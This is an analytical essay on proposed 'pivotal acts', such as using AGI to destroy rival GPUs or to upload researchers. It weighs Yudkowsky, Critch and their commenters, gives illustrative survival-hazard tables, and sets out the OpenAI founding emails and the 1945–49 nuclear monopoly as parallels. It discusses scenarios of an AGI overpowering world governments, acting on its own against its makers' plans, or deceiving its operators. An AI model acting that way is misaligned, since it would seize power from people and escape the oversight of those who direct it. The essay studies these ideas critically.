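A weak pivotal act would use an AI too weak to be dangerous, yet still stop everyone else from destroying the world. The idea is attractive because it would avoid the hardest part of alignment. Yudkowsky denies that any such act exists, for roughly these reasons:

1. If people could stop all other AGI projects with the abilities they already have, they could do it today, without waiting for better AI.
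2. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want anyone to stop them.
3. An AI that made the difference would have to find solutions that people couldn't find themselves and weren't close to finding.
4. An AI capable of this would be dangerous if it were unaligned, so its weakness can't be what makes it safe.

Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers maintain the properties that keep it stable. A sponge is safe without that effort, but building one doesn't prevent anybody else from building an AGI. He likewise argues that having a language model post scientifically literate arguments on social media might do some good but wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

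He also doubts that developers could build an AI with only the one ability they need. Methods that solve the problem they want solved generally also solve problems they don't want solved, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The AI also couldn't learn by failing a thousand times at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. It would have to learn in safe, inexpensive settings, and its good behavior would have to carry over to a very different setting where a failure could be fatal.

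The step from the third claim to the fourth is the most doubtful. An AI can do something beyond human ability without being dangerous. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperforms unaided biologists, and people don't generally worry that it will take over the world. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the kind of task the AI has to do. Stopping every AGI project means outwitting determined opponents in an open world, which is much more like fighting a war than predicting protein shapes.

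An AI might also help by doing ordinary work cheaply. For example, if a treaty limited the use of AI chips, a modestly capable AI could search shipping records for signs of a hidden data center. Yudkowsky could answer that this helps only governments that have already decided to act, and that their decision contributes more than the AI does. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a weak AI and a political agreement could together do what neither could do alone.

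Yudkowsky adds that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and haven't found any, which is some evidence that none exists. But few people have looked, and anyone who found a candidate outside the Overton window would have reason to keep quiet about it.

### A delay or a lasting end

In one discussion, somebody suggested attacking every semiconductor factory on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one. He argued that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved enough for the surviving chips to run an AGI, leaving the world in much the same danger. The questioner objected that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, having ten years would give people 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment.

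Rob Bensinger of MIRI takes a position between these two. He accepts a delay that comes with a second plan for using the time, but he prefers acts that can extend the delay as long as necessary, because the assumption that something unprecedented can be done within a fixed number of years is often wrong.

In the hazard model, the value of an act depends heavily on how long it lowers the hazard. Suppose the background hazard is 5 percent a year and the act has a 20 percent chance of failing, with every failure a catastrophe. If success lowers the hazard to 0.1 percent a year for good, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.8 × exp(−0.001 × 50), or about 76 percent. If success removes the hazard for only ten years, after which it returns to 5 percent, the chance is 0.8 × exp(−0.05 × 40), or about 11 percent. With no act, it is about 8 percent.

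The table adds a case with a second plan, in which the act brings the same ten years of safety. Researchers have an even chance of solving alignment in that time and lowering the later hazard to 0.1 percent a year.

| | Survival after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No act | 61% | 8% | under 1% |
| Act with a lasting effect | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Act followed by a ten-year respite | 80% | 11% | under 1% |
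| Ten-year respite with an even chance of solving alignment | 80% | 44% | 37% |

After ten years, the temporary act looks as good as the lasting one. The difference appears only when the hazard returns.

The last row makes the act look better than it is, because people would also work on alignment if nobody acted. If they had the same even chance of solving it within ten years, the probability of surviving 50 years without the act would be 33 percent rather than 8. The act would still be better, at 44 percent, but only because the world would be more likely to get through the first ten years. A respite helps much more if it also improves the research. If researchers working under constant threat had only a one-in-five chance of solving alignment, the probability of survival without the act would be 18 percent.

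Even the lasting act doesn't end the danger. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 29 percent after counting the risk of the act itself. MIRI's stable period would eventually have to lead to something more secure, but people would have centuries to find it.

As Yudkowsky described it, burning the GPUs would need to have a lasting effect. In one version, the act destroys all GPUs in clusters larger than four and prevents anyone from assembling new ones. It also has to withstand the reaction of governments and the many interest groups that would try to rebuild. AGI development would then stop until somebody decided to allow it again.

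A fixed limit on chips would become weaker as algorithms improved. Suppose building an AGI takes 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve this number every year. A limit of four chips would then stop preventing AGI in less than 15 years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly with so little hardware for experiments, but the limit would still have to tighten at some point.

Commenters found other gaps: ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and many small computers can share a job over a network. Chip designers could also study how the enforcement system recognizes forbidden chips and design one that it misses. A broader ban would close these gaps but do more damage to an economy that depends on computers. One reply was that a group powerful enough to destroy the GPUs could also make whatever further moves it needed. That may be true, but the pivotal act would then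 become indefinite policing of the world's computers. One critic concluded that the group would have to suppress humanity forever to keep it from building GPUs.

### The day after

The group would also have to survive the aftermath. One commenter had never understood what a successful AGI team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs, since every government on Earth would consider it an enemy. If the team couldn't defend itself, those governments would destroy it, rebuild the factories and continue the race in a more hostile mood. The team would therefore need an AI able to defeat all the world's armed forces. It would probably also have to replace the existing governments or bring them under its influence to keep society from collapsing. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than one that people could trust with full control of the future.

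Somebody suggested that an AGI could avoid a war by using propaganda to win over governments. The commenter regarded this as just another way of taking power.

Defenders of the example reply that surviving the reaction is part of the act. One of them imagined Iceland carrying it out. Iceland would have to keep other countries from bombing its AGI project and go on destroying new GPUs until humanity had worked out what to do next. If somebody bombed the servers or arrested the researchers, the attempt would have failed. This reply is consistent with Yudkowsky's description, but it implies that burning the chips is only a small part of the act.

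The same defender still thought the job much easier than full alignment. The group could have its AGI build a rocket and a Moon base with ten years of supplies, then move there before destroying the GPUs. The AGI would have to think about physics within a small volume of space, produce a few complicated machines and leave the rest of the world alone. An AI with full control would need to understand human psychology and moral philosophy, then steer the entire future when no one could stop it if something was wrong.

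A critic answered that even the limited AGI would have to understand people, since it might need to anticipate a commando raid or a missile attack on the laboratory. The defender thought distance would solve this problem. He also thought it plausible that an overwhelming display of force would make the whole world submit for about ten years, although he would have preferred a plan that didn't depend on this.

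Designing machines is a much narrower task than governing the world, as the defender says, so the claim that both require equally good alignment is too strong. But the later work of a pivotal act consists mostly of dealing with people. Somebody has to decide which computers hospitals may keep, what to do about a country that hides a factory, and how to negotiate with nuclear-armed states. If the AGI makes these decisions, it is no longer a narrow system. If humans make them, they need enough staff, knowledge and cooperation to do it for years, and a few researchers on the Moon would have very little of any of these.

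Yudkowsky acknowledged a political problem that would remain even if alignment were solved. He thought it looked far less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it. He could imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He didn't expect the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, to go along knowingly with any deliberate pivotal act. One reply was that a small state would come under enormous pressure after destroying so much of other people's property, and that several major governments would be tempted to seize its AGI. (They might also attack before the act took place.)

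The act could also damage the alignment research it was meant to allow time for. The critic who raised the danger of raids feared that scientists would see AI alignment as the obsession of megalomaniacs, and that the group would have only a handful of people to solve the problem. The defender answered that once the danger was over, humanity could argue about the act for twenty years, or a hundred. This holds only if the hazard stays low. In the example of a ten-year respite, if hostility to the field cut the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 20 percent, the probability of surviving 50 years would fall from 44 to 24 percent.

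### Aligned AGI in a few hands

Even if the act succeeded and governments gave in, a small group would control a system more powerful than everyone else combined. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) treats such a situation as a catastrophic risk of its own. It argues that a misaligned AGI able to dominate humanity may well do so, because power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned AGI of the same strength would do what its operators wanted, and they might want to rule. They could take control covertly or manipulate people into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power. Giving more people access would not necessarily help, since any one of them could try to subjugate the rest.

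This kind of misuse requires a fairly well-aligned system, because people who can't control their AGI can't use it to run a dictatorship. Better alignment can therefore lower the risk that an AI takes over while raising the risk that its owners do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but they conclude that many current methods plausibly do increase it. The remedies they consider essential include methods for controlling an AI that may be misaligned and, above all, good governance.

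A unilateral pivotal act would make this remedy hard to apply, because the act would override existing governance. The group would need an AGI that obeyed a few people against the wishes of nearly everyone else. A system that refused orders to use force without legal authority, or that an outside body could switch off, would prevent abuse but might also prevent the act. Limiting the AGI to one task would only partly solve the problem. Yudkowsky remarked that it would probably not be much harder to direct the machines that destroyed the GPUs at other targets, or to credibly threaten to do so.

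The survival figures do not include this risk. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the group uses its power to set up a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The 76 percent chance of a good outcome over 50 years then falls to 57 percent.

Supporters of a pivotal act can answer that somebody will have this power anyway, and that a conscientious group would be better than a ruthless one. This is a serious argument if the first aligned AGI decides who rules the world. But it gives every group that considers itself conscientious the same reason to act, including those that are wrong about themselves. A group could reduce the danger by handing control to an international body soon after the act, but it would then depend on the goodwill of the governments it had just disarmed.

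### Uploading researchers instead of disarming rivals

Some pivotal acts would not require attacking anybody. In one example from Arbital, fifty researchers run as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. To make this possible, an AI that can design advanced technology is told to build a device that scans human brains and runs them fast and accurately. Its developers have kept it from modeling human minds in great detail, so it must build the device without simulating whole human brains as tests.

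At that speed, a century of thought would take less than four days. A thousand years would take about five weeks, during which a hazard of 5 percent a year adds only about half a percent of risk. Arbital compares decades or centuries of unhurried research with a much shorter, rushed effort, and suggests that this difference alone could determine whether humanity achieves nearly all of the value it could or nearly none.

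Destroying chips lowers the rate of catastrophes, b, while uploading researchers raises the rate of good endings, r, without requiring anyone else to stop what they are doing. If both rates started at 5 percent a year and the uploaded researchers raised r to 100 percent a year, so that a good ending would take one year on average, the chance that catastrophe comes first would fall from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

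One supporter of this approach proposed that the uploaded researchers build a fully aligned AI, which would persuade the world to step back from the danger without deceiving or manipulating anyone. He admitted that the researchers or their AI would need to stop anyone who tried to destroy the world in the meantime. The plan would stay peaceful only if the group had a large enough lead and worked fast enough.

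It isn't clear that anyone could build the device before dangerous AGI became widespread. Simulating human brains at high speed would take very powerful computers, which could also run AI systems. One commenter argued that by the time people could run a human mind this way, they would already have AI that surpassed human ability. Another thought neuroscience would be the main obstacle, because an AI would need very general abilities to do it well enough. A limited AI might get around this by building a scanning system that works first on simple tissue and then on increasingly complex animals. People would then need the scanning system, rather than the AI, to scan human brains. This would make the AI's job easier, but it would take time, which rivals could use to catch up.

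Fast thinking would help much less with experiments. At 10,000 times normal speed, a one-day laboratory test would seem to last 27 years, and a month of training a new AI model more than 800. The researchers could make rapid progress on theory, but if alignment depends on observing real systems, they would spend most of their time waiting. They would also have to remain sane and cooperative through what felt like centuries, which nobody has ever done.

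Avoiding force would not remove the problem of power either. Fifty people who can do a year's thinking in less than an hour would have a huge advantage over everyone else, including their supervisors. Someone would have to choose the fifty and decide when to trust their answer. The group might also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals. One writer describes a case in which an AI has shut down every competing project, possibly on the authority of the UN Security Council, but pressure within the project still forces people to choose the final AI's goals quickly. They miss a flaw in one of the options, and humanity could slowly die out.

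The supporter who hoped for peaceful persuasion has since given up on using an aligned AGI for any pivotal act, because he thinks alignment is too hard. He would rather stop the development of dangerous AI and enhance human abilities until a later generation is better able to solve alignment.

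## Critch's objection: what the intention does before the act

In a forum essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that a plan to shut down all other AGI projects by force does harm as soon as an institution adopts it, even if the institution never gets the chance to carry it out. His case against pivotal acts centers on how other people would react while a group was still planning one.

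Critch uses "force" to mean violating, or threatening to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, a laboratory might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck their hardware. It might also use AI to mass-produce media campaigns that get competitors closed down by legal means, or demonstrate a frightening capability and tell everyone else to stop "or else".

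Critch wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view, but he had heard the argument for it from dozens of people in and around the effective altruism and rationality communities, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Some people who said that a laboratory should "just melt all the chip fabs" told him, when he pressed them, that they didn't mean it, but at least a dozen were serious. He objected to the jokes too, because they could badly frighten people who didn't realize the speaker was exaggerating.

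### The laboratory Critch imagines

Critch asks readers to picture an institution that spends years looking for a way to use AGI, its own or an ally's, against every other AGI project. It would first have trouble hiring, because only people who welcome, or at least tolerate, a very hostile attitude toward the rest of the world would take the job. Critch expects such people to distrust neighboring institutions and to be bad at working with them in good faith, so other institutions would stop wanting to help. A laboratory in this position would struggle to get outsiders to check its safety work, or to reach an agreement with a competitor that both will slow down.

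The distrust would also spread inside the laboratory. A few founders can share a feeling of "us against the world", but as the staff grows, people no longer all know each other, and some move to or from other institutions. A new employee who questions the plan may sound like an outsider, and colleagues may start to worry that he will betray it. MIRI's picture of an adequate project depends on technical leaders who are willing to abort, but if colleagues treat doubt as disloyalty, a person who thinks the system isn't ready has a strong reason to keep quiet.

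If the laboratory obtains a powerful technology, Critch expects its staff to feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defense. In the earlier example with a hazard of 10 percent a year, a team that gave in after six months instead of waiting the ideal 2.2 years would act with a 39 percent risk of failure. Its overall chance of success would be 58 percent instead of 67.

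Competitors would react as well. If one laboratory intends to shut down all the others, those that lose the race also lose any say over the future and any chance to try their own ideas about alignment. Critch expects this to make the race more desperate and every participant less careful. He also expects competitors to become afraid, because employees who change companies would tell them about the plan and they would learn that the laboratory was willing to invade their property. They might fear for their own safety, since an attack on hardware could accidentally injure people nearby.

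The fear only arises if the plan gets out. One comment on the essay gives good reasons to think it would, although the commenter was mainly arguing that such acts are impractical. An AGI might design chip-destroying robots in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factories that make them. Even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. The first designs would also surely fail and need rebuilding. Over years of such work, technicians would brag in bars and competitors would try to hire them away.

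A purely digital attack would be easier to hide but less complete. The same commenter pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy one known type of equipment in Iran. They estimated that it wrecked perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges there, whereas a pivotal act would have to stop every competitor.

The racing effect is more doubtful. Another commenter thought that companies already have more than enough reasons to race, so one laboratory's intentions would hardly matter. This is a fair point about speed, since fear can't make a company go much faster if it is already moving as fast as its money allows. But fear could change the company's behavior in other ways. A business that competes for customers can accept a common safety rule as long as its competitors accept it too. If it expects somebody to destroy its computers, it has reason to hide its work, refuse inspections and deploy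 its system before it is ready.

The commenter also suggested that an aligned AGI might carry out a pivotal act whatever its makers had planned, because the end of the world would ruin almost any long-term task they gave it. If competitors believed this, a laboratory couldn't reassure them by giving up its plan for a pivotal act, and they would fear anyone who came close to building AGI.

### A missing premise

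Critch sets out the argument he wants to refute in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to develop ways of destroying the hardware of the other projects.

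He accepts the first two steps, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". He denies that the third follows from them, because the owner of an AGI need not use it directly to shut anyone down. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to neutral and influential people who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those people can then help bring in regulation. The three steps leave out a premise from the fuller version of the argument, that nobody else will end the hazard if the first group doesn't.

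Critch calls the omission a fallacy. A commenter on Critch's essay replied that supporters of pivotal acts aren't reasoning badly but are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," since telling a worried researcher that AGI is the UN's job doesn't help if the researcher has no way to make the UN care.

This reply is right about the logic, since anyone can repair the argument by adding the missing premise. But the repaired argument is harder to defend. Its supporters have to show that persuasion will fail, and evidence that AGI is dangerous doesn't establish that. (If anything, strong evidence of danger should make persuasion easier.)

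Some commenters argued that persuasion would fail. One thought that the evidence had been available for decades and that impressive demonstrations would mostly attract investment. Another imagined a group whose AGI tells it that a rival project is one day behind and has botched its alignment. Nobody can pass a law in a day, so the commenter thought it worth considering a precise cyberattack that would disable only the rival system, or having the AGI move all of humanity into a virtual utopia at once. However, Critch's proposal starts before AGI exists, so the story mainly shows that outsiders need the evidence early. It counts against him if convincing demonstrations come only in the last few days, or if people see them and do nothing.

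### Who should hold the power to shut AI down

Critch thinks humanity should develop the power to destroy AI hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. His example is a non-nuclear device that people could deploy quickly and widely, and that emits an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that ruins electronics. He prefers this to explosives or brainwashing campaigns because it does less damage to everything else. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build and hold this power themselves.

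One of Critch's reasons is that the act itself is dangerous. Invading other people's property is dangerous enough when humans do it, and an AGI used for this might also be deceiving its operators. His other reasons are the racing and fear that the intention causes before the act. Competitors can't tell whether a developer that plans to destroy their hardware wants to protect the world or to win, because it is competing with them. A public body with no AGI project would be easier to trust, especially if it had to follow published rules about what counts as an emergency, but it would still frighten a government that expected to be its first target.

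Critch originally wrote that companies could provide evidence for "legitimate" global regulation. A reader objected that the word blurs together different complaints, such as that something doesn't work, is harmful, or hasn't been approved by some agency. Critch agreed and wrote instead about "a broader base of consensual actors". The change makes his distinction clearer because it puts consent ahead of official status.

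One commenter suggested getting the consent in advance. AI developers would sign a contract under which, once somebody builds the first AGI, all the others will stop on request and its creator will use it kindly in return. The creator would then need force only against the few who refused to sign. Such a contract might remove much of the fear, but only if the signatories believed the promise of kindness. They would have no way to enforce that promise against somebody who had the only AGI.

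Yudkowsky thought it was obviously impossible in real life for humanity to develop emergency shutdown powers. He told Critch to do it, or at least to get gain-of-function research banned, which should be far simpler, and promised to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch succeeded. Until then, he considered the proposal "a fairytale about what you wouldn't need to do in a brighter world". Critch answered that, looking from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but he didn't think it was productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. Critch doesn't claim that the cooperative route will probably work, so his case has to rest on how much harm the other route does.

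### What gain-of-function research shows

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had already brought up gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. He wrote that the world has plenty of ideas for regulating this work and has seen plenty of frightening demonstrations, yet has not banned it. He asked Critch how a demonstration of AI capabilities would lead governments to do better. Wentworth considered AI the harder case because its worst problems are hard to notice, whereas everybody knows what a plague looks like, and because there is far more money in AI.

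Critics of the comparison answered that governments might care more about AI, because a pandemic kills people but can leave the state stronger, whereas a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the officials watching it. One commenter pointed out that COVID-19 had strained both the American and Chinese states. Another thought American restrictions on selling AI chips to China should end the debate, since nobody had ever acted against gain-of-function research on that scale.

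The chip restrictions do show that a government will make large sacrifices over AI. But they restrict a rival, and a government has much more reason to do that than to restrict its own companies. The process Critch has in mind requires governments to do both.

Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought Wentworth's question was good but said gain-of-function research might be a single, partly random example. He suggested collecting more cases to get a base rate. Wentworth later wrote that he should probably lose some credit for the comment, because in the year since, the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI work. He still saw no ban and did not expect one.

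The example has also changed since 2022. In *Caring, the problem within*, part of a series of essays on risky virology, Wain-Hobson writes that dangerous gain-of-function research "took 13 years to crack". An executive order from President Trump led to progress after a change of leadership at the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. An earlier US moratorium began in 2014 and lapsed in 2017.

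Wentworth's claim that governments do not act on such dangers was therefore too strong, but the record is hardly encouraging for Critch. One country took 13 years to act, and its order doesn't bind anyone else. A dangerous AGI project could move to a country with no restrictions. One commenter suggested campaigning for a gain-of-function ban as practice for regulating AI, since people would learn where the obstacles are even if the campaign failed.

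### Comparing the two routes

Wentworth's more important criticism was that Critch lists the problems with a unilateral act without comparing it to the alternative. He thought a complete case would have to argue either that a unilateral act is so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one doesn't reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for a multilateral act does. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without counting the effects the intention has before the act. Wentworth said he had counted them. He thought aiming for a unilateral act makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", which outweighs everything else.

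Neither of them gave numbers, so the following comparison uses invented ones as an illustration. The background hazard is 5 percent a year. A laboratory needs five years to prepare its act, which then has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A process that involves many institutions takes ten years and succeeds with probability q. Either one ends the hazard for good if it succeeds. The laboratory's plan multiplies the hazard by m during the five years of preparation, while the process leaves it unchanged. The chances of success are

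Act: exp(−0.05 × m × 5) × 0.8

Process: exp(−0.05 × 10) × q

If the plan has no effect on the hazard, m is 1 and the act has a 62 percent chance of success. Even a process that is certain to work has only a 61 percent chance, because the world has to survive five more years first. The next table shows what happens as the plan makes the world more dangerous.

| Hazard while the laboratory prepares | Chance that the act succeeds | How likely to work the process must be to match it |
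|---|---|---|
| 5% a year (unchanged) | 62% | impossible: even certainty gives 61% |
| 7.5% a year | 55% | 91% |
| 10% a year (doubled) | 49% | 80% |
| 15% a year | 38% | 62% |
| 20% a year (quadrupled) | 29% | 49% |

If the plan doubles the hazard, its five years are exactly as dangerous as ten years at the normal level, so the two routes differ only in how likely the last step is to work. To match the act, the process then needs the same 80 percent chance of working. If the process were certain to work, the plan would lose its advantage by raising the hazard from 5 to only about 5.5 percent a year. Anyone who is optimistic about institutions should therefore reject the plan even if its side effects are small.

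Wentworth is not optimistic about institutions. If the process were a hundred times less likely to work than the act, q would be 0.8 percent, and the plan would have to multiply the hazard by about 20 before the process became the better choice. No amount of ordinary fear among competitors seems likely to raise it that much. So if Wentworth's estimate is right, his conclusion is too, and the disagreement is mostly about what governments can do. Critch says little about that in his essay. Several readers asked him to describe his "many viable options" for regulation, including one who asked for three.

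Some changes to the example favor the act. If the process took 13 years, as long as the American action on gain-of-function research, it would need a 93 percent chance of working to match an act whose preparation doubled the hazard. The process might also raise the hazard, because companies that expected strict regulation might hurry to finish before it took effect. If this raised the hazard by half for the whole ten years, even a process certain to work would do slightly worse than the act, with 47 percent against 49.

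The example also favors the plan by assuming that the laboratory will get its chance to act. Many laboratories might plan a pivotal act, but only one can be first to AGI. The others would frighten their competitors without getting the chance to act. Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-four chance of being able to act after five years, its plan doubles the hazard until then, and the world falls back on the ten-year process if the laboratory can't act. The plan is then worthwhile only if the process has less than a 48 percent chance of working, compared with 80 percent when the laboratory is certain to get its chance. This calculation also assumes that years of hostility don't reduce the process's chance of working. Critch's prediction about outside relations suggests that the plan would make cooperation harder for everyone who had to rely on it later.

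### Acting without having planned to

The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a middle position. He agreed that founding a "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company" was not necessarily a good idea, but he thought that a good person who happened to have an AI capable of a pivotal act should perhaps use it. By then he would know that AGI had arrived, AI was improving very fast, and existing regulation had failed to stop him. Alexander wanted people to spread this as a norm. He didn't expect it to speed up the race, since bad people can seize power regardless of the norm, and good people should be happy for any other good person to get there first.

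His proposal might avoid most of the harm that Critch predicts, because no institution would spend years recruiting and organizing for an attack, but it would also mean acting with less preparation. In the example, a planned act that doubles the hazard has a 49 percent chance of success. An improvised act after the same five years, with the hazard unchanged, does better if its risk of catastrophe is below 38 percent, even though the planned act's risk is only 20 percent.

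One commenter wanted AGI developers to take pivotal acts more seriously, and much earlier, than Alexander did. The commenter argued that refusing to think about them means giving up in advance on every future in which the first AGI is very powerful. The commenter compared the situation to nuclear weapons, which forced governments to adopt strategies that would once have sounded insane, and wanted the major players to discuss the possibilities openly. Open discussion differs from the private planning that Critch describes, and it could even lead to an agreement. But competitors who heard a company discuss its options would probably wonder which one it had chosen.

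Alexander's norm has a similar weakness. If everyone knows that well-meaning developers will disarm the others as soon as they can, each laboratory will expect whoever is ahead to disarm it. Good people could accept this calmly if they agreed about who was good, but if they don't, each has a reason to be the first able to disarm the others.

Alexander was more worried that somebody would act without being sure that their own AI was aligned. He saw this as an ordinary cost-benefit question and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased. Critch's essay gives one: a team that has waited years to make a difference will want to believe that the time has come. Even without bias, the risk grows with the number of teams. If five teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that their system is safe enough, the chance that at least one makes the mistake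 is 67 percent.

Another commenter proposed that a group with safe AGI should first try to persuade governments and use force only if that failed. The commenter admitted that the fallback might become the whole plan, because the group would have to decide when to stop persuading and could stop very soon. Governments that knew about the fallback would also be negotiating under threat.

A defender of pivotal acts tried to show that consent matters less than Critch thinks, using the example of a harmless virus that would make everyone immune to all other viruses. Getting approval and distributing it through ordinary medicine would take a decade or more, and many people would die in the meantime, so the defender thought that releasing it without approval was obviously right. The example stipulates that the virus is harmless and works. A government that heard a laboratory was preparing to infect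 the whole world would have no such guarantee, and would have to consider raiding the laboratory.

### The OpenAI founding emails

Critch's essay makes predictions but gives no real cases. Emails that came out in the dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI, which Musk helped found in 2015, provide a partial test of the fear Critch describes. In them, some of OpenAI's founders wrote privately about the leader of another AI laboratory.

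In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a 2017 email quoted by Futurism, two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk was afraid Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create one, so "AGI dictatorship" here is their description of his worry.

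The same email applied the worry to Musk, who wanted to be both chief executive and a major shareholder. The two men warned that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had told them that he didn't want such control, but they answered that the negotiations had shown how important it was to him. Musk called the email "the final straw" and told them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Two days after the email, a close associate of Musk's reported that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had also lost a lot of trust in the process. Musk left less than six months later.

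Parts of this fit Critch's account well. Fear of what one laboratory would do with AGI became a stated reason for running a second one, and a few years later Musk started a third, xAI. As Critch predicts, the distrust also spread inside the second laboratory, among a few founders who knew each other well. The emails are also a problem for Alexander's norm, because Musk didn't think Hassabis was a good person to win the race and Musk's co-founders weren't sure about Musk.

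Other parts of the emails don't fit Critch's argument. Nothing in them indicates that DeepMind planned to shut anyone down by force. Musk was reacting to what he took to be its philosophy. So people can fear a rival's victory even without a planned pivotal act, which supports the commenter who thought there were already more than enough reasons to race. A real plan would presumably have frightened Musk more, but the emails can't show how much more. They also don't show that fear made anyone at OpenAI less careful about safety, which Critch's argument depends on.

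Commercial motives make the case harder to interpret. When Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI published emails showing that he had supported turning the laboratory into a for-profit company and had wanted to merge it with Tesla, his car company, which would serve as its "cash cow", according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) adds OpenAI's claim that he was lashing out because the merger had failed. Someone who wants control of a valuable company may find the threat of a rival dictator a convenient argument. The warlike language could also be about business. Around the time of OpenAI's founding, Altman was talking about salaries when he told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war".

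The trial didn't settle whose account of these motives was right. In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity, and OpenAI had accused him of suing to help xAI. Musk said he would appeal. Both sides were by then preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the newspaper's follow-up, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), so each had a lot of money at stake in whether people believed its version.

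The private emails are still better evidence than anything the parties said in court. When Musk complained about DeepMind in 2016, he had no lawsuit to win and xAI did not exist. He may have been exaggerating to spur on his colleagues, but it seems more likely that he was partly afraid and partly ambitious than that he made up the fear. How much the fear added to the race is a separate question. AI became so profitable that other companies would probably have entered the field anyway. The result of comparing the two routes depends on whether fear raises the hazard by a tenth or multiplies it by four.

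## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Many Americans expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and some argued that their country should use its lead to prevent this, by threats or war. This episode is the closest historical parallel to the argument for a pivotal act.

Strategists call such a war preventive, because it aims to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to a threat the attacker believes is imminent. The best-known advocates of using the American lead were Bertrand Russell, a philosopher famous for his pacifism, and John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory.

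### What Russell and von Neumann said

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government strong enough to prevent wars and saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to it. In September 1945 he wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and established a world empire with the atomic bomb, though he added that he "should not dream of advocating" this. He went much further in a magazine article the following month, writing that if the Soviet Union refused to join an international confederation after time to think it over, war would be justifiable and a pretext would be easy to find. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz quotes both the letter and the article.

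In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Russell then proposed an alliance that would threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted inspection. In a letter to the psychiatrist Walter Marseille on 5 May 1948, Russell (1948) wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without a war. He predicted that in such a war Soviet troops could overrun Western Europe, which would then be "lost to civilization for centuries". He thought war would be worthwhile even then, though he preferred to wait if waiting could save Western Europe.

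Scholars still disagree about what to call this position. According to Blitz, Russell advocated a conditional threat meant to prevent war, much as a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty wants a confession, not an execution. Perkins (1994) distinguished conditional from unconditional advocacy of preventive war and called Russell's conditional. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins didn't mind which label people used, as long as they understood that Russell thought the West should go to war unless the Soviets accepted controls.

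Russell once called the story that he had supported a preventive war "a Communist invention", but when a BBC interviewer asked him about it in 1959, he said that it was entirely true and that he didn't repent of it, as The Spectator (1996) reports. He also said in the interview that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to carry it out. The difference between a threat and a plan for war matters more for judging his motives than for judging the risk, because in 1948 he expected the threat to fail.

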